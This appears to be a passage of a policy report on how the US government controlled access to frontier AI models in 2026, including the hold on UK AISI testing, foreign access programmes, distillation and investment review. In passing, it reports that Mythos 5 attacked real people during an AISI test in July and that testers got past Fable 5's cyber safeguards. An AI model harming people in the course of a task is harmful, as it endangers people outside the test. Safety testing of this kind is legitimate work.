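| CAISI agreements | Provide models for testing before and after release | None |
| Executive Order 14409 | Give up to 30 days' access to covered models, and choose trusted partners with the government | None |
| September accord | Hire independent auditors and strengthen internal controls | None reported |
| October reporting duty | Disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm | None |
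| Is-informed letter from BIS | Get a licence before exporting the named model | Criminal and civil penalties |

Only the last of these has clear legal force, and it applies whether or not the company took part in the others. Both sides can therefore be right about the documents they cite. A developer can lawfully ignore the first two, but officials who dislike its decision can still send it a letter overnight.

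No public report names a company that declined a review and released its model anyway, though such a case would be the best test. The available evidence is how the government treated two companies that cooperated to different degrees. OpenAI accepted a limited release and had approval for a full one within two weeks. Anthropic reportedly had approval for Fable 5 too, but it argued against withdrawing the model and received an export order the same day.

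The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court and officials believed they had proof of a dangerous flaw. Still, it suggests that refusing a request is seriously risky and that taking part in the review does not guarantee safety. Kessler, the head of BIS, removed some of the doubt in July when he warned other developers.

"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of what the largest American developers of closed models face, but not of the whole industry. Open models are exempt, and many companies with weaker models are unlikely to hear from the government. A real licence would in some ways be easier for developers, because applicants normally know the criteria, get a decision with reasons and can appeal. The present system gives developers none of these protections.

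Conner accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model, and that another administration might also have acted against Anthropic, but he objects to unchecked discretion. He imagines the administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that anything like this has happened, but because the list of trusted partners is secret, outsiders could not easily find out if it did.

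### Would a statutory agency do better?

Martijn Rasser, a critic of the June order, proposes that Congress create an agency to review models. In June, such an agency could have tested Amazon's jailbreak itself and published a finding that came from neither company. The law creating the agency could also set a deadline for the review and define what evidence justifies a delay.

Conner wants Congress to do something similar, though not necessarily by creating a new body. He would give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. He describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. The Congressional Research Service also lists mandatory testing before release among Congress's options, and warns that a voluntary system may leave gaps if major developers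 decline to take part.

One objection is that the industry would capture the agency. OpenAI has asked for stricter rules than the executive order contains, and The Decoder, a technology news site, suspects that both real safety concerns and business interest are behind the request. Mandatory reviews favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers, secure facilities and delays over far more revenue than a start-up can. Reviews could also shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market. The agency would need the developers' cooperation to understand their models, and would probably hire many of its experts from those companies.

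The other danger is political interference. A president who can choose and dismiss an agency's head can press the agency to approve a friend's model or delay a critic's. A statute would not prevent this, but publishing the reasons for decisions and allowing appeals would make it harder to hide.

Both objections apply at least as strongly to the current arrangement. A small group of companies commented on the draft framework, outsiders have never seen the result, and officials who answer to the president decide who gets early access. A more convincing objection is that Congress could make a bad system permanent. A law that fixed today's threshold would soon cover too many models or the wrong ones, while one that let the agency change it freely would restore much of the discretion that critics dislike. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the agency to publish its criteria and renew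 them every year or two.

A statute would also not automatically help foreign testers. An American agency would answer to Congress for American security and might see little benefit in letting another government test a model the agency had already reviewed. If Congress wanted to keep AISI's contribution, the law would have to provide for it, for example by letting the agency share models with approved foreign institutes and use their findings in its review.

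## Why did Washington ask developers to hold models back from British testers?

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request.

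Neither government has published the request. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Politico relied on a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. This confirmation is fairly good evidence that officials made the request, because the British source had no obvious reason to help the American ones. But nobody has revealed the request's date, its wording or how long officials meant it to last.

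### A request with no law behind it

The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also gave another reason, "Because they're American companies", and said this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

The claim about past policy is plausible only if it means that American agencies look first. In April AISI was the only non-American government body with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI also tested Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch. American agencies may have seen both models even earlier. But in late June, OpenAI executives said that no voluntary framework for sharing models with the government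 existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, so any policy at that point was informal. Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The request differed from the June letter to Anthropic, in which the Commerce Department cited a statute, demanded a licence and threatened penalties. ONCD does not issue export licences, and no report mentions a legal basis for its request or a penalty for refusing. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the White House "ordered" companies to stop sharing, but Politico's sources described something weaker than an order.

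Refusing could still have had consequences for the developers. According to The Straits Times, the October reversal meant developers could share models with Britain "without running afoul of" the administration, which suggests that until then they risked its displeasure. Anthropic had seen in June how quickly such displeasure could lead to an export order. The companies did not object to the request, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

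### What happened to Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times said that comparable American organisations did get access, and that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. The British government avoided criticising Anthropic, and a spokesperson pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Officials privately feared that American developers were becoming protectionist.

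Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the same model as Fable 5.1, which it released to the public on the same day, but with more permissive safeguards. AISI's staff could presumably study Fable 5.1 as customers from launch day and try to break its safeguards. But they could not measure what the model would do with the cyber safeguards off, and they lost the chance to report a weakness before anyone could exploit it.

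It is unclear whether the White House's request was the reason Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. According to Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026), Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. That statement concerns use of the model after launch, not testing beforehand, but it shows that Anthropic was consulting the government about foreign access. Politico took the absence of a British test as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the request.

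Butcher and Kommersant go further and say the request prompted Anthropic's decision. But Kommersant dates the White House's decision to late September, and Anthropic had already held the model back by September 1. Either officials had asked by August, or Anthropic held the model back for another reason.

However, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, with the model's cyber classifiers off, before OpenAI released it on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. American agencies may have finished with OpenAI's model in time, or OpenAI may not yet have received the request.

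### Was there a second withheld model?

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The article mentions three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. But it relies on Politico's story about the request, and neither company had confirmed refusing AISI access to any of the three. Stan's account of the same story names only Mythos 5.1.

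The public evidence therefore points to one withheld model and a request that may have affected others. AISI tested Opus 5.5 in simulated hacking challenges that it published on 23 October. Any customer could use the model by then, so the results don't show whether AISI had it before release.

### When "first" becomes "only"

If the United States tests a model first, Britain can still test it before release, provided there is time left. Suppose a developer has a nearly finished model on 2 October and plans to launch it on 1 November. A 30-day US review, the longest that the June executive order provides for, would take up all the time before the launch.

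| Schedule | US review | Days left for AISI before launch |
|---|---|---|
| The review takes the full 30 days | 2–31 October | 0 |
| The review ends halfway | 2–16 October | 15 |
| The developer postpones the launch to 15 November | 2–31 October | 14 |
| Both governments test at once | 2–31 October | 30 |

The first schedule makes a British test before release impossible, even though nobody has forbidden one. About two weeks would be enough for AISI's automated tests, but not for the specialist work needed to follow up a worrying result.

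Postponing the launch costs the developer two weeks of sales, and few developers in a close race would accept that loss for a foreign institute with no legal powers. A policy of "America first" is therefore likely to prevent British testers from getting access before launch unless the American review ends early or someone reserves time for AISI.

A staged release can give AISI time to test a model before its public launch. If trusted partners get the model on 1 November and the public gets it on 1 December, AISI could test it in November. But this would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted users.

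Testing in both countries at the same time would solve the scheduling problem. But it would weaken the protection the White House says it wants, since British staff would learn what the model could do while American agencies were still fixing their systems. How much that matters depends on how likely AISI is to leak.

### Which explanations have evidence behind them?

The only security explanation from an official is that the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. This makes some sense, because a leak from a tester would do most harm before those systems were fixed. But a large organisation can't fix everything in 30 days, and AISI is only one possible source of a leak. According to Butcher, AISI's former chief scientist Geoffrey Irving told the Guardian that AI companies' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, models held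 back from AISI could still be stolen from the companies, which is a bigger risk.

In July, before the dispute, Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that restricting allied safety institutes weakens the evidence base without improving American readiness for a crisis. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. On that view, the United States also loses when AISI has to wait.

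The official's remark about American companies is a different justification. It depends on where the developers are based, so it would apply even if AISI's security were perfect.

Some observers connected the decision with AISI's July test, in which Mythos 5 attacked real people. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) linked the two in its headline but noted that Anthropic had not. AISI (2026) calls the July events "a serious incident", so doubts about AISI's containment would have been reasonable. But no official has publicly given those doubts as the reason, and the reported request was about who tested first, not how AISI secured its tests.

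A more mundane possibility is that a pause in testing disrupted plans for Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic and AISI both paused some cyber tests after the summer's incidents. But Anthropic has not said that this happened, and AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra shows that a safer kind of test was available.

Some evidence suggests a political motive, but it is indirect. Kommersant reports that President Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, but it does not show that he had AISI in mind or that the remark led to ONCD's request. The two governments did disagree about regulation. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had promised at the United Nations to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek common safety standards, while Trump preferred to let developers largely regulate themselves.

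Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of institutes that relies on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Both were responding to the Mythos 5.1 news about two weeks before Politico revealed the request, and neither claimed to know what officials had discussed.

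### The reversal and AISI's access since

According to the Telegraph, as cited by Butcher, the administration restored AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as companies asked to hold models back, so either the request went to more companies than Politico knew of or the new permission applied to developers generally.

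The White House has not publicly explained the change. It is unclear whether AISI must still wait for the American review to finish. If so, a full 30-day review could shut AISI out again even if no one renews the request.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The reported reversal came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1.

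AISI has since had access to at least two of the restricted or recent models. Its results published on 23 October included Mythos 5.1, so Anthropic had provided that model by then. On 1 December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported tests of OpenAI's newest model with its cyber safeguards disabled, a setup ordinary customers can't use. The tests used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had reviewed for security and in which it had planted no route for an attacker.

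Neither result shows that AISI had the model before release. No public record appears to show whether AISI tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4 models before launch. In September, The Next Web suggested judging the Mythos 5.1 decision by whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached AISI in time, but outsiders still can't tell whether it did.

### Should Britain demand access or rely on it less?

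Lobbying worked within weeks, but the White House can make the same request again. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

A British legal power would have helped against ONCD's request, because OpenAI and Anthropic could have replied that they had no choice. It would be much weaker against a formal American order. If the Commerce Department required a licence to give AISI a model and refused to grant one, the developer could not obey both governments. It would probably obey the American one and, if necessary, stop selling the model in Britain.

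The wording of the power would also matter, because Mythos 5.1 was not available in Britain and a law covering only products on sale there might have missed it. Such a law could reach Mythos 5.1 through Fable 5.1, but only if AISI could demand the underlying model with its safeguards off. The amendments Narayan was preparing to announce on 12 October included a stricter duty on operators of critical infrastructure to report AI-related security breaches, but that duty alone would not give AISI a model to test.

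Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make AISI less dependent on early access. They suggest that it help build a British AI testing industry by setting requirements for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify companies that met them. They also want AISI to do more research on neglected problems, such as identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. They warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, and concede that the industry role would need a political decision to widen its mandate.

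Most of this work could continue if Washington cut off access again. McBride goes further, calling any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". But none of this work replaces early access to a dangerous model. AISI can always test models with downloadable weights, but these lag behind closed ones, so AISI would learn about new hacking skills months after some attackers might have begun using them.

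### Could allies recognise each other's tests?

Allies could also agree to accept each other's results, so that no government had to test every model. American and European medicines regulators already do this with many inspections of drug factories, while keeping the right to do their own. If the NSA had measured a model's hacking skill and Britain accepted the result, AISI could spend its limited time testing the model's safeguards.

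For this to work, both sides would need to test the same version of the model under similar conditions. Scores depend heavily on details such as how many tokens the model may use, so two competent teams could easily get different results. Sharing AISI's Inspect software would help, but the international network's July guide does not cover the kinds of test that matter most here.

Each government would also need to see enough of the other's work to trust it. The American benchmark is classified, and Britain might learn only whether a model had passed the threshold. Intelligence agencies could exchange the details in secret, but AISI could not then publish them for the companies and other governments that use its findings.

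Recognition could also mean giving up a national veto. If Britain promised to accept an American finding that a model was safe enough, it could no longer act on its own doubts. This would change little for now, because AISI cannot stop a release, but it would limit any power that Parliament created later. American officials can already delay a release in practice, so they would give up more and would probably refuse to be bound by a British result.

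Two governments could avoid much of this problem by recognising each other's measurements while making their own decisions. For example, both could accept that a model had completed a certain cyber range in 6 of 10 attempts, and each could decide for itself whether that was too dangerous.

Even then, they would lose some of the benefit of a second team. AISI got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards within hours, although Anthropic had reportedly tested the model with the US government before launch. If Britain had accepted the American result, it might have missed the weakness. Joint testing, which AISI and CAISI tried in 2024, would keep both teams without making either wait for the other, but Washington would have to let the British start before its own review ended.

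## How do foreign companies get access, and who is shut out?

Most foreign companies use American models as ordinary customers, with every safeguard on. Developers restrict some models because they are good at hacking. Foreign access to these requires a place in a programme for vetted defenders, a security product that runs the model in the background, or an American parent company or employer that already has access.

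### Project Glasswing's foreign members

The first 50 or so members of Project Glasswing were mostly US companies, according to Newswav's *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*. Banks, regulators and governments in other countries lobbied for access, or at least for briefings on Anthropic's findings, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. An expansion on 2 June brought the total to about 200, but Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

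Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats an unnamed source's list of 14 of the countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. All but India and Switzerland were among the 18 partners that the AI diffusion rule had exempted from its control on model weights. Britain is not on the list, but Telecompaper's *BT becomes first UK member of Anthropic's Project Glasswing* reported that BT, the telecoms company, had joined.

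One new member lost its place within days. A Wired report cited in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identified it as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. The White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic did so immediately, before officials had threatened export controls.

There is little public evidence against SK Telecom. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. It once owned about 6.6% of China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, but sold that stake in 2009. The company slightly overstates its case when it says it has no ties to China, since it still lists a holding worth about $17 million in a joint venture with China Unicom. The stronger concern is its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large Chinese interests in chips and energy. But SK hynix,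 a memory-chip maker in the same group, got access to Mythos in the same expansion, and Tom's Hardware mentions no objection to its access.

The other two big Korean carriers also denied being the company in question. LG Uplus, which uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, said it had never applied for Mythos, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

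The June order then cut off every foreign member from Mythos 5. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reported that some Glasswing organisations could still use the older Mythos Preview because the letter named only the two newer models. Foreign members were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations at first.

In October, Glasswing's members joined Specialized Access, the highest of three tiers in the Cyber Verification Program. The other two are Red Team Access and Defense Access, and only Defense Access is open to individuals. Existing members did not need new approval for "current models", which leaves room for a new review when a stronger model arrives. Anthropic said it was still working with the US government to admit more organisations abroad.

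By November, vetted organisations could apply for the next version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which does not limit applications to American organisations. Anthropic has not published how many approved organisations are foreign, so outsiders can't tell whether the programme has regained the reach it had in early June.

Anthropic's eligibility rules are public but leave it a lot of discretion. Anthropic considers the laws an applicant operates under, whether someone might divert the model's abilities, and whether a government could compel the applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Export licensing officers ask similar questions. However, a company that BIS turns down can appeal within the Commerce Department, while Anthropic's page describes no appeal process.

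### Getting the results without the model

In August, Anthropic opened a less direct route to Mythos 5. Business customers can have the model scan their code through a service called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. Customers never prompt the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when users can do so, and much less likely when they receive only a finished product such as a patch. The announcement sets no nationality condition, so a French manufacturer could presumably use the service without joining Glasswing.

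This route still gives away some sensitive knowledge. Much commercial software contains open-source components that thousands of other organisations use, so a customer that scans its own code may also learn about flaws in theirs.

Approved members of the Cyber Verification Program can also apply to offer a managed service, in which their own staff run the model on a customer's code and deliver a report or the corrected software. A security firm with access might help a foreign hospital this way. In October Anthropic was not yet accepting applications for products that customers would operate themselves.

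OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, relies heavily on such intermediaries. In June its partners could build GPT-5.5, with some cyber restrictions relaxed, into the security products and services they sold, according to ITPro. By August Daybreak had two tiers. According to Pipeline, Blue covers general defensive work and Red covers closely supervised work such as penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own systems. OpenAI also gave some members GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model less likely to refuse risky tasks.

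Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco, Sophos and Cloudflare among the new partners. Sophos is British and Accenture is incorporated in Ireland. Two more partners, EY and PwC, are international networks headquartered in London. A partner's nationality matters less here than in Glasswing, because a partner such as Cisco has customers worldwide.

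| Route | Early June 2026 | Under the June order | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations, with new members from more than 15 countries | No Mythos 5 for foreign members; some organisations kept Mythos Preview | Members moved to a tier reviewed with the US government; foreign total unpublished |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Partners could build GPT-5.5 into security products | Unaffected, since the order named only Anthropic's models | Two tiers, with several partners based outside the US |
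| Foreign staff of American firms | Could use what their employer used | Barred from both models, then allowed Mythos 5 from 26 June if the employer was on the approved list | The bar no longer applies |

### Foreign staff and subsidiaries

Before June, an engineer in the Munich office of an American company could usually use whatever model the company paid for. The June order made access within such teams depend on nationality and location. The terms of 26 June helped the foreign employees of approved organisations, but the published wording does not make clear whether a subsidiary incorporated in Germany counts as part of the organisation or as a separate foreign person.

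HSF Kramer warns that multinational teams could face the same difficulty again, and advises companies to check their contracts and plan for a sudden loss of access. It also notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If that data let Anthropic block only foreigners next time, Washington would face less commercial pressure to end the order quickly.

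### Limits that developers set themselves

Developers had excluded some foreigners long before the US government did. Anthropic's terms prohibit use in certain regions, including China. RTÉ reported that OpenAI's products are also unavailable there, although some people reach American chatbots through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on use in unsupported regions to cover any organisation controlled from such a region through ownership, wherever it operates. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. OpenAI already kept its products out of the country, however, so the new element was the ownership test.

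The 50% figure is an example of control, so a company below it may still be excluded. Suppose a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. The Beijing company's economic share of the firm is 36%, but it controls the holding company, which controls the firm, so Anthropic's wording would probably exclude the firm.

Anthropic's two main reasons were that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer, and that a subsidiary abroad could use Claude to help its parent build a competing model. The rule differs greatly from the June order, as examples of hypothetical users show.

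| User | Anthropic's own rules | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| British bank in London | Allowed | Barred |
| The same bank's office in Shanghai | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese citizen working for a German company in Munich | Allowed | Barred |
| Singapore company, 60% owned from Beijing | Barred | Barred |
| California company, 60% owned from Beijing, with American staff | Barred | Allowed, because a company incorporated in the US is not normally a foreign person |

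The ownership rule suits a government worried about Chinese intelligence better than the order does. It doesn't restrict allies, and it covers a Chinese-owned company in California that the order missed. But it relies on corporate records that a determined buyer can obscure, and it doesn't stop someone from opening an account under a false name.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic and OpenAI object when a rival distills their models without permission.

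In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of such attacks. In June, according to The Standard, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter that Reuters saw. The letter described Alibaba's alleged campaign as the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic.

| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
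|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across the first three developers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

All these figures come from Anthropic, which wants stricter controls on China, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to the companies. According to TechYes, OpenAI has made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, but OpenAI competes with DeepSeek.

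The Alibaba figures suggest why such campaigns are hard to stop. Anthropic dated the campaign from 22 April to 5 June. Spread evenly over those 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges across 25,000 accounts come to about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send. A limit on each account would therefore catch very little, so the developer has to spot a pattern across thousands of accounts that look unrelated.

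The copying is also cheap. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, the campaign would have collected about 29 billion tokens. Even at the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2, the answers would have cost about $1.2 million, while developing a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability the copier gains. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes training several smaller models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1, which greatly improved their reasoning. By comparison, 28.8 million exchanges is a lot, and even DeepSeek's 150,000, which Anthropic says targeted Claude's reasoning, could be useful if the questions were well chosen.

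Ordinary access therefore lets a customer copy some of a model's abilities. The customer never receives the weights and learns nothing about abilities it doesn't ask about. But it owns any rival model it trains on the answers, and the original developer can't switch that model off or add safeguards to it. Anthropic warned in its letter that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview. The Alibaba campaign ended four days before Fable 5 went on sale, so it probably copied weaker models.

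Export law gives developers little help against copying. As Osmonbekov (2026) points out in Fortune, current controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, and few ordinary answers contain controlled technology. Contracts forbid the practice, but an American company would struggle to enforce one against a developer in China that used false names. According to VKTR, Fable 5 redirects some suspected distillation requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so that a copier learns from the weaker model. The regional and ownership bans make copying harder, since a banned company has to set up false accounts, but Anthropic's figures show the bans have not prevented it.

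### When the foreigner is an investor

A foreign company can also seek access by buying part of a developer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, can review any deal that would give a foreign buyer control of an American business. The committee can impose conditions or ask the president to block the deal.

A 2018 law extended CFIUS reviews to smaller stakes in some businesses, including those that develop "critical technologies". CFIUS can review such a stake, whatever its size, if the investor gets a board seat, a role in important decisions about the technology, or access to "material nonpublic technical information". For a critical technology, this means unpublished know-how needed to design, develop, test or produce it, and doesn't include financial results. Qualifying investors from Australia, Britain, Canada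 and New Zealand are exempt from these rules on small stakes.

Export classification largely determines which technologies are critical. The definition of critical technology includes items that BIS lists for certain reasons, such as regional stability, and emerging technologies controlled under the Export Control Reform Act, but not EAR99 items. The 4E091 entry for model weights was a regional-stability control, so a developer with a large enough unpublished model had a critical technology while the entry lasted. BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, and with it the clearest reason for treating frontier weights as critical. For 18 days, the June letter may have provided another reason, because it relied on the Act's section on emerging technology, but nobody has tested that reading in public.

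Suppose a South Korean chipmaker buys 1% of a developer and receives a monthly briefing on its training methods. If those methods are a critical technology, CFIUS can review the purchase. If sending them to the chipmaker would also require an export licence, the parties generally have to notify CFIUS at least 30 days before completing the deal. If the methods are not on any control list, the briefing alone does not give CFIUS power to review the purchase. The 2018 law might still cover the developer because it holds sensitive data on over a million people, but a briefing on training methods would not trigger a review on that ground.

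Two South Korean chipmakers, Samsung and SK hynix, invested in Anthropic and also received Mythos through Glasswing. Using a hosted model does not normally count as access to technical information under CFIUS rules, because the user sees the model's answers but not the methods behind them. Investment review would therefore be poorly suited to controlling a customer's account. In SK Telecom's case, the White House asked Anthropic to close the account.

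CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, and none about a frontier developer's investors appears to have become public. The closest known case involved Rain AI, a chip start-up backed by Sam Altman. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the US government had made a venture fund backed by Saudi Aramco sell its shares in the company. Developers can also turn investors away themselves. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to CNBC.

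### Weights on foreign servers, and China's draft controls

American developers already let cloud partners run some models abroad. Anthropic's instructions for Google Cloud customers include "global", "eu" and "us" locations. Choosing "eu" normally keeps the processing in the EU, which requires a copy of the weights in a European data centre. This helps European customers comply with rules on where their data may go, but they still depend on Anthropic and Google, which can switch the model off.

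On 16 October 2026, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

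| Activity | China's draft | US position, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Run a domestic model on servers abroad | Controlled if the model is restricted | An export, but it normally needs no licence |
| Let foreigners use a model hosted at home | Exempt | Not an export of the model on BIS's older view, though Commerce required a licence for two models in June |
| Publish the weights | Simplified licensing, with an exemption for technology already public | Generally outside export controls |

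The Chinese draft explicitly makes the distinction that BIS drew in its cloud opinions between sending software abroad and letting foreigners use it. This makes commercial sense for China, because its developers can sell the use of their best models abroad while keeping the weights at home. The June order did not make this distinction. If China adopts the draft and Washington repeats the order, it could be legally easier for foreigners to use a restricted Chinese model over the internet than a restricted American one.

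China's draft is stricter than US law on published weights. Even a simplified licence gives officials a chance to delay a release. A foreign company that relies on Chinese open models could keep the versions it had already downloaded, but might have to wait for the next one or never get it.

### How others have answered the risk

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the June order before a G7 meeting as a warning against relying too much on American technology, according to The State of AI, a news site. The site also reported that European officials had renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", meaning the ability to build and run models without depending on another country.

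Those plans came before the order. The European Commission had announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres in February 2025, and India's cabinet had approved a national AI programme worth over 103 billion rupees, then about $1.25 billion, in March 2024. The order gave supporters of such plans a good example, but it is hard to show that it changed government spending. India had also just benefited from the American route. Business Today (2026) reported that organisations there were among Glasswing's new members.

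South Korea strengthened its ties with Anthropic during the shutdown. On 17 June, with both models still offline, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed a memorandum with the science ministry. The company named SK Telecom, which had lost Mythos days earlier, among its local partners. South Korea has its own chipmakers and carriers but no model as strong as Mythos, so it may see an alliance with Anthropic as more promising than trying to replace it.

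### Does restriction push users to Chinese open models?

Critics of the June order often argued that it would help China. Kate Koren, a CSIS analyst who used to work at the Commerce Department, told Reuters that China was more likely to catch up the longer American companies had no system for releasing new models widely, according to Hiru News. Her claim is about competition between developers, and there is weaker evidence on whether foreign customers switch suppliers.

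China itself is the best example of users switching to other models when they are shut out. RTÉ reported that the absence of ChatGPT and other OpenAI products spurred the growth of Chinese models such as Alibaba's and Baidu's. This is plausible because companies there had no lawful way to buy the American product. But the Chinese government also blocks foreign websites and requires public chatbots to register, so Chinese models would probably have dominated at home even if OpenAI had wanted to sell there.

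Elsewhere, the June order was a poor test of whether losing access pushes companies to open models. It lasted 18 days, and a foreign company that lost Fable 5 could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Switching to another American model takes much less effort than installing and running an open one. If a company moves to an open model months later, its reasons could easily include price or a good new Chinese release as well as fear of another order.

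Chinese open models are good enough to be a realistic alternative for some work. Kimi K2.7, for example, also found the flaws in Amazon's report. For harder cyber work, a defender who switched would have been using a model several months behind the best closed ones, which matters if attackers have the newer models.

Downloaded weights protect a company from a sudden cut-off equally well whether they come from a Chinese developer, Meta in the United States or Mistral in France. A company that mainly fears a cut-off therefore has no special reason to choose a Chinese model. Restrictions give foreign companies a reason to want a model they can keep, but how many choose a Chinese one depends largely on whether American and European developers publish models that are as good.
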